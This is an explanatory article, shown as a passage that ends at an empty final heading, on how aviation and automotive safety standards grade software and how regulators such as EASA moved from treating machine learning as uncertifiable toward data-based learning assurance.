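# How functional-safety opinion on certifying machine learning shifted from 2016 to 2024

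## How safety standards grade software and what they expect of it

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electronic and software systems, such as a car's brake controller or an aircraft's autopilot, responding correctly to their inputs. Engineers build these systems to published standards, which assume that someone can state in advance what each function must do and then point to the code that does it. That assumption is hard to meet with machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. Between about 2016 and 2018, safety engineers argued that learned software did not fit the standards. By the end of 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the international standards bodies had published guidance on how to assure learned software.

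IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for safety-related electronics. ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles, as *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2012) noted for the US transport department. DO-178C, which covers airborne software, has a separate origin. The first DO-178 dates from the early 1980s and IEC 61508 from the late 1990s, although *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, lists DO-178C among the standards that grew out of IEC 61508.

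### From a hazard to a grade

All three standards tie the rigour of the work to the harm a failure could cause. The resulting grade is generally called an integrity level. In aviation it is called the development assurance level (DAL), and engineers derive it from a functional hazard assessment. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from French industry, describes how this works. Engineers list what the aircraft has to do before they consider its architecture. They then assess what would happen if each function failed, and the level depends on how severe the consequences would be.

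Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, considered several uses for a camera function that finds and reads airport signs. The table lists those uses alongside the failure classes in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular on large aeroplanes.

| Failure class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | DAL | Use of the runway-sign camera |
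|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A | Fully autonomous taxiing (A or B, depending on the aircraft) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | As above |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | Cockpit alerts or automatic braking |
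| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | About 10⁻³ or less | D | Information for the pilot |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E | None |

One camera and one piece of software could serve every use in the last column. What moves the grade is how much stands between a misread sign and an accident: a pilot looking out of the window when the camera only informs, and very little when the aircraft taxis itself. The assessment can also attach a number to each failure. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) has a notional example for a camera that finds the runway during an approach. "Runway not detected" counts as a major failure, level C, with an allowance of one in 10,000 approaches. (That is a rate per approach, so it does not compare directly with the hourly figures above.)

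A system's architecture can lower the level that one of its parts must meet. For the alerting and braking use, Dmitriev and colleagues trained two neural networks of different design on images from different flight simulators, ran them side by side, and added a monitor that blocks the output when they disagree. The function stays at level C, but each network needs only level D. This argument depends on how independent the two networks are, because the monitor cannot catch a mistake that both make.

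Car makers use the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest). Below A is QM, for quality management, which requires only ordinary good practice. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that analysts score severity (S0 to S3), the probability of exposure to the dangerous situation (E0 to E4), and controllability, meaning how hard it is for the driver to avert the harm (C0 to C3). They then look up the level in a grid, reproduced in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* If no score is zero, the level depends only on the sum of the three scores. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

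Braking for a pedestrian who is not there can get a stricter grade than failing to brake for one who is. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) analyses SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator and uses a camera to recognise pedestrians. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the risk of a death is high, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes hard for no pedestrian, which engineers call ghost braking, the result can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. If an analyst gives both hazards S3 and E4, the missed pedestrian, at C1, totals 8 and is graded ASIL B, while ghost braking, at C3, totals 10 and is graded ASIL D. Ghost braking would still reach ASIL C if its severity were one class lower. The scores are judgements, and *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018), from the vehicle engineers' society SAE, offers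 example results for motion-control systems.

IEC 61508 uses the safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest) based on the probability that a safety function fails. The scales are not interchangeable. An ASIL, unlike a SIL, includes an assumption about drivers. The letter grades are also easy to confuse, because DAL A is the strictest aviation grade and ASIL A is the mildest automotive one. Even careful writers mix the scales. The National Academies give fly-by-wire flight controls as an example of SIL 4, although aircraft certification grades them by DAL.

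### What a higher grade buys

Under ISO 26262, the team writes a safety goal for each hazard, and the requirements derived from that goal inherit its ASIL. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) count 75 techniques in the software part of the standard, which specifies how strongly each is recommended at each ASIL. For error handling, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation (falling back to a reduced but safe service) at ASIL C. At ASIL D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy.

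DO-178C sets objectives that developers must meet. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, count 43 for verification alone. The software's level determines which objectives apply and which need someone independent to check the work. At level D, one of the lowest, developers must still write and test high-level requirements, but the objectives for low-level requirements, the detailed ones programmers write code from, no longer apply.

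Engineers usually draw the work as a V. Down the left side they go from requirements to architecture to the design of each unit, with the code at the bottom. Up the right side they test each unit against its design, the assembled parts against the architecture, and the finished system against the requirements. SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A requirement one level down makes "imminent" exact by stating that the pedestrian component must act when the radar estimates less than four seconds to collision. The architecture then splits the job among a radar unit, a pedestrian detector, sanity checks and a brake manager. DO-178C requires links between requirements, code and tests, but it lets teams do the work in a different order.

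Standards rely on this paperwork because testing cannot show that software fails rarely enough. Software fails when an input triggers a mistake made during development, rather than by wearing out as a pump does. If a system runs for T hours without failing, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/T per hour. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore takes three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems, but notes that in complex ones either nobody can determine all the states or there would be too many tests to run.

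Standards instead rely on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more work required where a failure would do more harm. The conclusion that this work makes failures rare is an inference. A level A certificate records how hard people looked for mistakes but contains no measured failure rate for the code. The FAA treats even the probabilities engineers calculate as an aid to judgement, not a replacement for it.

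### Traceability and structural coverage in five lines

Simplified a good deal, the last step of a pedestrian-braking system might look like this:

```
def brake(pedestrian, time_to_collision):
    command = 0
    if pedestrian and time_to_collision < 4.0:
        command = 1
    return command
```

Suppose the team has written two requirements. R1 requires full braking when the camera reports a pedestrian and the time to collision is under four seconds. R2 requires no braking otherwise. Traceability is the documented link, in both directions, between each requirement and the code that meets it and the tests that check it. Here R1 is linked to the third and fourth lines of code and R2 to the second. Tracing each line back to a requirement exposes any line that no requirement called for. If a programmer had left in a line that cancels braking above some speed, a reviewer would find no requirement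 linked to it.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. DO-178C uses a stricter measure at each higher level:

- Statement coverage (level C) means that the tests run every line. One test is enough here, with a pedestrian present and three seconds to collision.
- Decision coverage (level B) means that every decision also comes out both ways. A second test, with no pedestrian and three seconds, makes the `if` false.
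- Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC (level A), means that the tests show each condition changing the outcome by itself. That takes a third test, with a pedestrian present and five seconds to collision.

Testers write the tests from the requirements, then measure coverage to find code that the tests did not exercise. According to Dmitriev and colleagues, a gap can result from an unintended function or from a weakness in the requirements or the tests. Full coverage does not prove the code correct. If the programmer had typed 3.5 instead of 4.0, all three tests would still pass. A test at 3.9 seconds would catch the error, and a tester would know to write it because R1 specifies the threshold.

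### Where the word "pedestrian" comes from

The five lines take `pedestrian` as a plain yes or no. In SMIRK that answer comes from a trained model, a neural network that looks at the camera image. A neural network is mostly a long series of multiplications and additions, and what it does depends on the numbers it multiplies by, its weights. No programmer chooses them. The National Academies describe how training sets them: an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of weights to reduce a "loss function", a score of the model's errors on the training data. In symbols, for training images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels u₁ to uₙ, and a model h with weights θ, training looks for the θ that makes the average loss

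(1/n) · Σ loss(h_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ)

as small as it can. It rarely reaches zero, and a zero on the training images would guarantee nothing about new ones.

Inference means running the finished model on new inputs. Safety engineers have mostly studied systems whose developers freeze the weights before inference, so the network in the vehicle performs a fixed calculation and does not learn on the road. Online learning, where the weights keep changing in service, is a harder problem, and Delseny and colleagues and Dmitriev and colleagues both exclude it from their analyses.

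A model can do well on images it has trained on and badly on others, so developers hold some data back. Borg and colleagues kept three separate sets: development data for training, internal test data for checking progress, and verification data, which must not influence the training in any way. Only the verification data gives a fair estimate of generalisation, which is how well the model performs on unseen data. SMIRK's targets are statistical. It may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and in 99% of five-image sequences it must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image.

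Such figures hold only for the conditions that the data represent, which engineers write down as the operational design domain. SMIRK's domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A good score under those conditions is not evidence that SMIRK would perform well on a city street in the rain.

### How much weight a document carries

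Guidance on machine learning has come out in many forms, some of which are not binding. According to EASA's *FAQ n.19117*, implementing rules, which the European Commission adopts as regulations, are binding in full. Acceptable means of compliance rank below them and are voluntary, but an applicant who follows one is presumed to have met the rule.

DO-178C is an industry standard backed by regulators. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) recognises it as one acceptable means of compliance, and the FAA has a matching circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Neither document is mandatory, but a company that chooses the FAA's route must follow it in all applicable respects. ISO 26262 has less legal backing. According to Delseny and colleagues, regulators approve whole vehicle models and do not certify car equipment, and manufacturers adopt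 the standard voluntarily, partly for the commercial advantage.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also publishes documents that are not full standards. It issues a publicly available specification (PAS) when the need is urgent, with a narrower consensus than a full standard requires, and must convert it to a full standard or withdraw it within six years. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but cannot handle the situation, began as a PAS and became a full standard in 2022. A technical report (TR) provides information and sets no requirements for companies to comply with.

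In a concept paper, a regulator gives an early view of what it expects to ask for. Dmitriev and colleagues described the machine-learning guidance available in 2023, including EASA's, as anticipated guidance rather than final certification standards. Such guidance helps a company plan, but following it does not create a presumption of compliance. A Notice of Proposed Amendment is a later, formal step. EASA's *Regular update of Commission Regulation (EU) No 748/2012*, a routine example, proposes changes to a binding regulation and to the voluntary material that accompanies it. The existing text stays in force until the Commission or EASA adopts the new one.

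A regulator can accept a learned function in one aircraft before any general rule covers it, but the next company to apply has to make its own case. A company may propose its own alternative to DO-178C if it can show equivalent safety, and EASA then approves it for that product. EASA can also agree special conditions, which bind the applicant. In the United States, the FAA's *AC 20-171* (2011) described how to propose a replacement for all or part of the earlier DO-178B.

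## Why machine learning was thought not to fit the standards

DO-178C and the first edition of ISO 26262 both date from 2011, before deep neural networks (ones with many layers) were an issue for cars. Doubts about certifying neural networks predate both standards. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) collected 64 papers on checking safety-critical machine learning, 29 of them from 2002 to 2007. Most of those 29 concerned networks that adjust an aircraft's flight controls. A later two-phase FAA study, by NASA and then Honeywell, compared such adaptive systems with DO-178B and DO-178C.

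Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in a 2015 report for NASA, thought the hardest problem was writing requirements that completely describe what a machine-learning system does. Borg and colleagues summarise the other problems it identified as untestable requirements, poor documentation and opaque designs. For cars, Spanfelner and colleagues had raised the requirements problem in 2012, and Koopman and Wagner included machine learning among the obstacles to certifying self-driving cars in 2016. In 2017, Salay and colleagues drew on the work of Bhattacharyya, Spanfelner, and Koopman and Wagner. Five objections of very uneven quality recur in this literature.

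### Non-determinism

The weakest objection is that learned software is non-deterministic. Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", unlike conventional ones. That fairly describes training, which usually starts from random weights. But a network with frozen weights repeats the same arithmetic, so the same image normally produces the same output. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from the aircraft industry, describe the outputs as "neither random nor unpredictable". They offer no measurements, but the repeated arithmetic is enough to support the first part of that claim, that the outputs are not random.

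"Normally" allows for some hardware effects. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change the last digit. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A chip that splits a long sum among many processors may not add in the same order each time. Developers also train a model on powerful computers and then move it to a small one on board, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that subtle discrepancies can appear there. Engineers have to control these effects in any numerical software.

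The objection makes more sense for a system that keeps learning in service, because its output for the same input can change over time. The *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020) from AVSI, an aerospace research consortium, concluded that early uses in commercial aviation would avoid this problem because they would be limited to systems that finish learning before entering service.

Some people who call a neural network "non-deterministic" may mean that engineers have no way to know what it will do with an image nobody has tried. A change too small for a person to see can alter the network's answer, even if the network always gives the same answer for the same image.

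### A training set in place of a specification

ISO 26262 expects a complete specification, and Spanfelner and colleagues asked what that would be for recognising a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that rules only partly capture such human categories, and that people also need examples. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) likewise point out in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that no text or model can define every way a runway may look in every light and weather. Developers instead collect perhaps millions of images and bet that these will complete the requirement.

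The strongest objection is that training examples, unlike a specification, do not cover inputs that nobody has tried. Requirement R1 in the braking example defines the correct response for every possible time to collision, whereas ten thousand labelled photographs define it only for those photographs. Dangerous situations are rare, so the photographs may include few of them, and a network may learn incidental details of the collection. Training does not count as verification either, because it only fits the model to the examples.

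Engineers can still specify part of the behaviour. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, show how. Write F for the detector and I for an image:

- A sufficient condition identifies some images that must count: if I satisfies it, then F(I) = yes. Their example is an upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected. It leaves out a person in a wheelchair.
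- A necessary condition rules some images out: if F(I) = yes, then I must satisfy it. Their example is that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall.
- An invariant is a change g to the image that should not alter the answer: F(g(I)) = F(I). Adding snow to the scene is one.

Each of these covers an unlimited number of images, so developers can use it to generate training data, test the finished model or check its output on the road. But a computer can check the sufficient condition only if it can recognise a leg, and nobody has a complete specification for legs either. Salay and Czarnecki suggest describing the body with something like a wire-frame figure instead of words. These methods narrow the gap but don't close it, and there was little research on it. None of the solutions proposed in the 64 papers that Borg and colleagues collected addressed the specification of requirements.

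The objection concerns the task as much as the technique. A programmer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would have no complete specification to work from either, and Salay and colleagues suggest that such functions may need machine learning. The objection is much weaker where a network replaces a calculation that engineers already understand. Collins Aerospace, for example, used a small network to recommend cruising altitudes in place of a slower conventional algorithm. In such a case, the old algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any test input.

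### Traceability

Engineers can trace the top-level requirement for a pedestrian-detection network up to the hazard of hitting someone. They can also write requirements for the training data and check the data against them. But they cannot trace requirements down to the network's weights. Vidot and colleagues describe the trained model as one large mathematical expression, in which no weight or group of weights corresponds to a requirement.

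That link helped support two claims: that the software does what it should, and that it does nothing else. AVSI explains that aviation engineers support these claims with requirements-based testing and a transparent design. Tests on held-out images give some evidence for the first claim. The second is harder to support because a network could have learned the equivalent of the leftover line that cancels braking above some speed, and a reviewer would have no line of code to find.

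Pruning shows that a network's parts are only loosely tied to its function. Developers can often remove more than 90% of a network with little effect on its performance. AVSI compares this to deleting dead code, which is code that can never run. But a programmer can explain why the code can never run, whereas developers usually choose which weights to prune by measuring how little each contributes to the output.

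Developers who log which data and settings produced each version of a model can investigate a fault and reproduce the training, but the log does not explain what the model's weights do. Researchers have also built tools that explain a network's individual answers, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced an answer. Salay and Czarnecki would accept such an explanation as safety evidence only if it reflects the model's actual calculation. Some tools instead generate a plausible account of how a person might have justified the answer.

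### Why one picture gives 100% coverage

A layer of a typical network does roughly this:

```
def layer(inputs, weights):
    outputs = []
    for row in weights:
        total = sum(x * w for x, w in zip(inputs, row))
        if total < 0:
            total = 0
        outputs.append(total)
    return outputs
```

Each row holds the weights of one neuron. The neuron multiplies its inputs by those weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. A single image runs every line, so statement coverage is complete. A layer may have hundreds of neurons, so some totals will almost certainly be negative and others positive, and the same test will take both branches of the `if`. Because the `if` has only one condition, this also satisfies MC/DC, the measure for level A. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise write that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test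 case can give 100% coverage.

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests execute. It is useful for hand-written software because the important distinctions are in the branches. In a neural network they are in the weights, which the code treats as data. A test with one image of an empty road could therefore give 100% coverage even if the network was wrong about the image, and coverage would still be 100% if someone replaced all the weights with random numbers.

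By 2018 researchers had proposed substitutes for the ordinary coverage measures, including an adapted form of MC/DC and "neuron coverage", the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. Salay and Czarnecki note that the ordinary measures work directly on decision trees, which are learned models made of explicit branches. For neural networks, the substitutes do only part of what the ordinary measures do for code. When tests miss a line of ordinary code, the tester can look up its requirement and write another test, but an inactive neuron doesn't point the tester to a requirement. The objection is therefore correct, but it follows largely from the lack of requirements and of links to them.

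### Retraining

When a programmer fixes one line of code, reviewers can concentrate on that line and whatever depends on it. Retraining a model, however, may change every weight, since many different sets of weights give a low loss. Salay and colleagues note that two training runs on the same data may produce models that behave alike but differ greatly in structure. It is therefore hard to reuse any part of an earlier safety assessment after retraining.

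AVSI recommended that developers collect data in service, retrain the model on the ground, freeze it again and repeat the verification before the new version flies. This makes updates expensive but does not prevent certification of the first version. When AVSI began its project, one of its questions was how much retraining a change such as a new sensor would require.

### How much of ISO 26262 still applied

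Salay and colleagues went through all ten parts of ISO 26262 and found five places where a learned component needed different treatment from other software.

The first is hazard analysis. The standard defined hazards by malfunction, but a driver may trust an assistance system too much and stop paying attention, which can cause harm even when nothing has malfunctioned. They therefore recommended a broader definition. The second is the analysis of faults. A neural network can have faults that ordinary software cannot, such as bad training data, so they asked for fault-finding tools suited to machine learning. Its failures resemble those of ordinary software, since it gives a wrong output for some input, so they left the standard's failure analysis unchanged.

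The third area is training sets, for the reasons already given. The fourth is how much of a system should be learned. In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues trained a network to steer a car directly from sensor data, with no separate parts for finding the lane or planning a path. ISO 26262 relies on a stable structure of components that people can examine one by one. In an end-to-end network, any internal structure emerges from training and may change when the network is retrained. Some end-to-end systems also need exponentially more training data. Salay and colleagues advised that the standard should allow machine learning only inside individual components.

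For the last area, they assessed the software techniques that Part 6 of the standard lists. Of the 75, 34 apply to individual units of software, and they sorted these into three groups:

| Judgement | Example |
|---|---|
| Applies as it stands | Testing values at the boundaries of the input range |
| Applies if adapted | Walking through the design with reviewers |
| Does not apply | Never using one variable name for two purposes |

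About 40% of the unit-level techniques, or roughly 14, fell into the last group. The share was about the same among only the techniques that the standard recommends. Many of the techniques that it highly recommends did apply directly, but mostly at the lower ASILs, so the standard was least useful for software whose failure would do the most harm.

The 40% figure is a judgement by three researchers. It partly reflects the fact that many of the techniques assume a language such as C, in which a program is a sequence of commands, and would also suit other mature styles of programming badly. Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard state the purpose of each technique. For example, it could require some accepted way of making a design clear instead of a rule about variable names.

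They wanted a different standard, and they explicitly rejected disqualifying functions that nobody can fully specify. The standard could require conventional programming where a complete specification is possible. Elsewhere, they wanted it to accept a partial specification and add requirements for data and fault tolerance, because they doubted that better training data alone would make errors rare enough for a high ASIL.

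A year later Salay and Czarnecki turned this advice into draft requirements. They reviewed every requirement in Part 6, this time counting 83 methods, and estimated how many would still apply when there is no specification and when people cannot interpret the model. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the results over the four ASILs.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
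|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

Verification here means activities such as inspection and code analysis. By this count, an opaque model hinders verification more than a missing specification does, which is some evidence that requirements are not the whole problem. Testing can partly compensate, but only if testers know the correct outputs. A pedestrian-detection network is usually opaque and also lacks a specification, a combination the table does not include.

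Their draft first rules out machine learning for any safety requirement that engineers can acceptably program. Machine learning would not be allowed for "Detect obstacles within 10 metres", because radar or laser sensors and ordinary signal processing can do the job, but it would be allowed for "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". Developers would then have to write the strongest partial specification they could, set requirements for the data, and justify using any model that is harder to interpret than the task needs. They would also have to examine why each test passed or failed, since a network can produce the right answer for a bad reason.

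### What aviation engineers concluded

AVSI used stronger language than Salay and colleagues. Its report describes certification of safety-critical systems with embedded learned components as "unattainable using existing certification tools and processes", because of problems with interpretation and traceability. The project's members came from Airbus, Boeing and eight other organisations, including NASA and the FAA, which had seven people on it. They searched the literature, worked out a development process for learned systems and studied ways to contain such systems in operation.

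The word "existing" matters in that passage because the same report recommends ways to adapt the certification process quickly. It describes one use that needed almost no change, in which engineers tune the settings of a conventional flight controller with machine learning and then verify the controller in the usual way. For learned functions on board, the project concluded that a simpler monitor could keep the aircraft safe if it could detect and stop bad behaviour in time.

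SAE International's G-34 committee and WG-114 of its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued a joint report on AI in aviation. SAE published it as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). EUROCAE's description refers to "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used", and Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported the conclusion as a need for new means of compliance. According to the aviation news service AIN (2021), the report reviews current standards and possible uses of AI, and sets out a staged plan for a new standard.

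Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise both the AVSI study and the joint report more mildly, as finding that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. This reading fits the committees' next step, which was to start writing a standard to supplement the existing ones. Vidot and colleagues did not expect the underlying regulations to change either, at least for systems trained before installation. The law requires equipment to perform its intended function under all foreseeable conditions, and a learned system can be held to that requirement like any other, but the accepted methods of showing compliance were not sufficient for learned systems.

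In the automotive literature, Borg and colleagues came closest to declaring machine learning incompatible with the standards. They wrote that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks), and they expected that closing the gap would take new standards rather than updates to the existing one. They still planned a system they thought engineers could certify, which would hand control to conventional software whenever the network received an unfamiliar input.

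### What practitioners thought in 2017

Their view came partly from six workshops with Swedish industry, including Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. Participants worked through a camera system that detects animals on the road, and several of their questions had no answer in ISO 26262. These included what complete test coverage would mean for a neural network, and whether a wrong classification could count as a hardware failure, for which the standard sets target rates. Counting it as one would have helped, because engineers accept that hardware occasionally fails at random. Salay and Czarnecki read the standard as treating every failed software test as serious at any ASIL.

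In July and August 2017, Borg and colleagues then surveyed people who work on safety-critical systems. They recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups and received 49 responses, 38 of them from people working mainly in Europe. Twenty respondents worked in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace. None claimed to be an expert in machine learning, and eight knew nothing about it.

- 29 of the 49 agreed that machine learning in safety-critical applications would be important to their organisation, and eight disagreed.
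- 29 said that their organisation considered learned features particularly difficult to verify and validate, 20 of them strongly.
- 10 thought that their organisation was well prepared.

Twenty-nine respondents rated robustness, meaning correct operation despite bad inputs or difficult conditions, as an extremely important challenge. Only three of the 16 people who wrote comments on that question named non-determinism as the main problem. Respondents who knew more about machine learning tended to worry more about opaque models (a correlation of 0.61). The most popular solution was simulated tests, which 18 people called extremely promising. Researchers had mostly proposed mathematical proof, control theory and statistical methods instead.

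The survey's 49 respondents were volunteers, so it is a rough guide to what interested engineers thought and cannot represent the profession. Because it was run only once, it cannot show whether anyone later changed their mind. The evidence for a shift in opinion by 2024 comes instead from what regulators and standards committees published.

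## What the new guidance put in place of the missing requirements

EASA asked for evidence about data in place of the missing specification. Under its guidance, developers define the conditions in which a model has to work, show that their data covers those conditions, and measure how the model performs on data it was not trained on. Ordinary requirements still apply to the system around the model.

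The approach came out of a ten-month project with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that was developing autonomous flight software and so had an interest in finding a workable route to certification. When the project's report came out in 2020, EASA called it a first major step in defining "learning assurance". The report proposed a W-shaped development process and used a camera system that guides landings as its example. A second project ran until May 2021. Its report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), covered matters that the first had left out, such as moving a trained network onto aircraft hardware. The second report carries a disclaimer that nothing in it creates an expectation of future approval.

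EASA built its concept paper partly on this work. Issue 01, published in December 2021, covers only Level 1 AI, which assists a person who still makes the decisions. Issue 02, published in March 2024, adds Level 2, in which the system can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees and can override it. Both issues offer a first set of objectives, and EASA stresses that neither is "definitive or detailed guidance".

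Issue 02 defines learning assurance as planned, systematic actions to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough and be robust. The definition follows that of development assurance but replaces errors in design and code with errors in learning.

### From the operating conditions to the aircraft

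The W is the ordinary V with a second V for data and learning set inside it. For a camera that finds the runway, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Developers write requirements for the component, including how reliable it must be. They also define its operational design domain as a list of parameters with ranges, such as distance, time of day, image brightness and blur from vibration. The range for one parameter may depend on another.
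2. They write requirements for the data. These cover its accuracy, resolution, labelling and origin, and how well it has to represent the domain.
3. They collect, label and clean the images, then divide them into three sets: training data, validation data for comparing candidate models, and test data.
4. They choose the type of model, the training algorithm and the loss function, and set the performance they expect.
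5. They train and compare models until one performs well enough on the validation data.
6. They evaluate that model on the test data, and check how it copes with sensor noise, fog and inputs from outside the domain.
7. They freeze the model and convert it into a program for the aircraft's computer. EASA expects the usual software guidance, DO-178C, to cover most of this step.
8. They repeat the test on that computer, explain any differences, and verify the component and then the whole system against their requirements.

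A separate check then confirms that the developers used the data correctly and completed the verification. In practice the steps overlap, because the team returns to the data or the training settings after a bad result at step 6. EASA warns that going back may spoil the test set, since the developers have learned something from it, and they may need to collect a new one.

EASA numbers its objectives, with DM for data management and LM for the learning process. Six of them show how the guidance responds to the objections of 2016 to 2018:

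| Objective | What the developer has to do | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07 | Verify throughout that the data is complete, representative, correct, traceable and properly divided | Training examples replace part of the specification |
| DM-08 | Confirm at the end that the domain and the data sets were appropriate, and that the test data covers the whole domain | Code coverage reveals nothing about which situations the tests missed |
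| LM-02 | Set requirements for the model, the training and the acceptable results | There are no detailed design requirements between the function and the weights |
| LM-04 | Give numerical limits on how far performance may fall on unseen data | Examples do not define the response to inputs nobody has tried |
| LM-05 | Record the results of training, including how the error fell | No programmer wrote the model, so there is no design record to review |
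| LM-06 | Record any pruning or compression after training and assess its effect | Nobody can tell by reading the network whether a removed weight mattered |

DM-07 is the closest substitute for checking a specification. EASA suggests judging whether data is complete by dividing the domain into cells, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counting the images in each. Dividing five parameters into ten ranges each produces 100,000 cells. A tester can tell from an empty cell which images to collect, but could not tell that from an inactive neuron. However, the cells cover only the parameters someone thought to list. EASA concedes that nobody can codify every background an image might have, and that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

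The final check on testing in Issue 02 is coverage of all pairs of domain parameters. The same example has only 1,000 pairs of ranges, so this is feasible. Tests that cover every pair could still miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions combine, such as a low sun, a wet runway and faded markings.

The new guidance still requires traceability, but in a different form. Developers must trace every data set to its source, be able to reproduce each operation on it, and trace the domain's parameters to the operating conditions of the whole system. No objective requires them to trace a requirement to a weight.

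Retraining still takes a lot of work, but companies can reuse more of what they did before. If a company moves an approved model to a newer version of its training software, EASA expects the company to meet the learning objectives again, but most of the evidence about the data still counts.

### How many test images are enough

Under LM-04, developers should provide a generalisation bound. This is a statement that, with probability above 1 − δ, the gap between the error rate they measured and the rate the model will have in operation is smaller than ε.

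One kind of bound works from the training data and the complexity of the model. EASA gives this example, where N is the number of training samples and d, the VC dimension, measures how many different patterns the type of model could fit:

gap < √( (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

Suppose d is one million, which is modest for a neural network. With a million training images and δ = 0.05, the formula limits the gap to 83 percentage points, which is useless. Lowering that limit to one percentage point would take about 120 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of data.

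The alternative is to ignore how the model works and test it on images held back from training. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, then applies. For a fixed model and n independent test samples, the probability that the measured error rate is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 3.69 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 images, which a company could collect. If the model gets 3% of them wrong, its true error rate is between 2% and 4%, with 95% confidence. For ε = 0.0001, the number of images rises to about 184 million, because a hundred times the precision takes ten thousand times the data.

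When errors are very rare, the formula requires more data than necessary because it doesn't account for their rarity. Under the same 3/T rule that applies to flying hours, 30,000 independent images with no errors would support an error rate below one in 10,000.

The calculation assumes a fixed model and independent samples. If a team tries 100 models on the test set and keeps the best, the calculation has to allow for the chance that any of them did well by luck, and the number of samples needed rises from 18,400 to about 41,500. Cima and colleagues make a related correction to the 2020 study, whose wording had blurred the line between choosing a model and testing it. They allow tests of several models on the same data only under careful control. Independence is harder to achieve with video because successive frames from one approach are nearly identical. A set of 18,400 frames from a dozen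 landings is therefore closer to a dozen independent samples than to 18,400.

The bound also fails if the test images do not represent operating conditions. Suppose a model misses the runway in 2% of daytime images and 30% of dusk images, and only 1% of the test images show dusk. The measured error rate will be about 2.3%. If a fifth of real approaches happen at dusk, the error rate in service will be 7.6%, far outside the one-point margin. Testing more images in the same proportions would narrow the margin but leave the estimate near 2.3%.

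DM-07 and LM-04 therefore depend on each other. EASA suggests statistical tests that compare the distribution of simple quantities, such as altitude or brightness, with what developers expect in operation, but notes that these tests may be too shallow for images. It also asks developers to monitor whether inputs in service stay inside the domain. Monitoring can catch a night landing by a system meant for daylight, but it will not necessarily reveal that dusk is more common in operation than in the test data.

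### What EASA left open, and what it has proposed since

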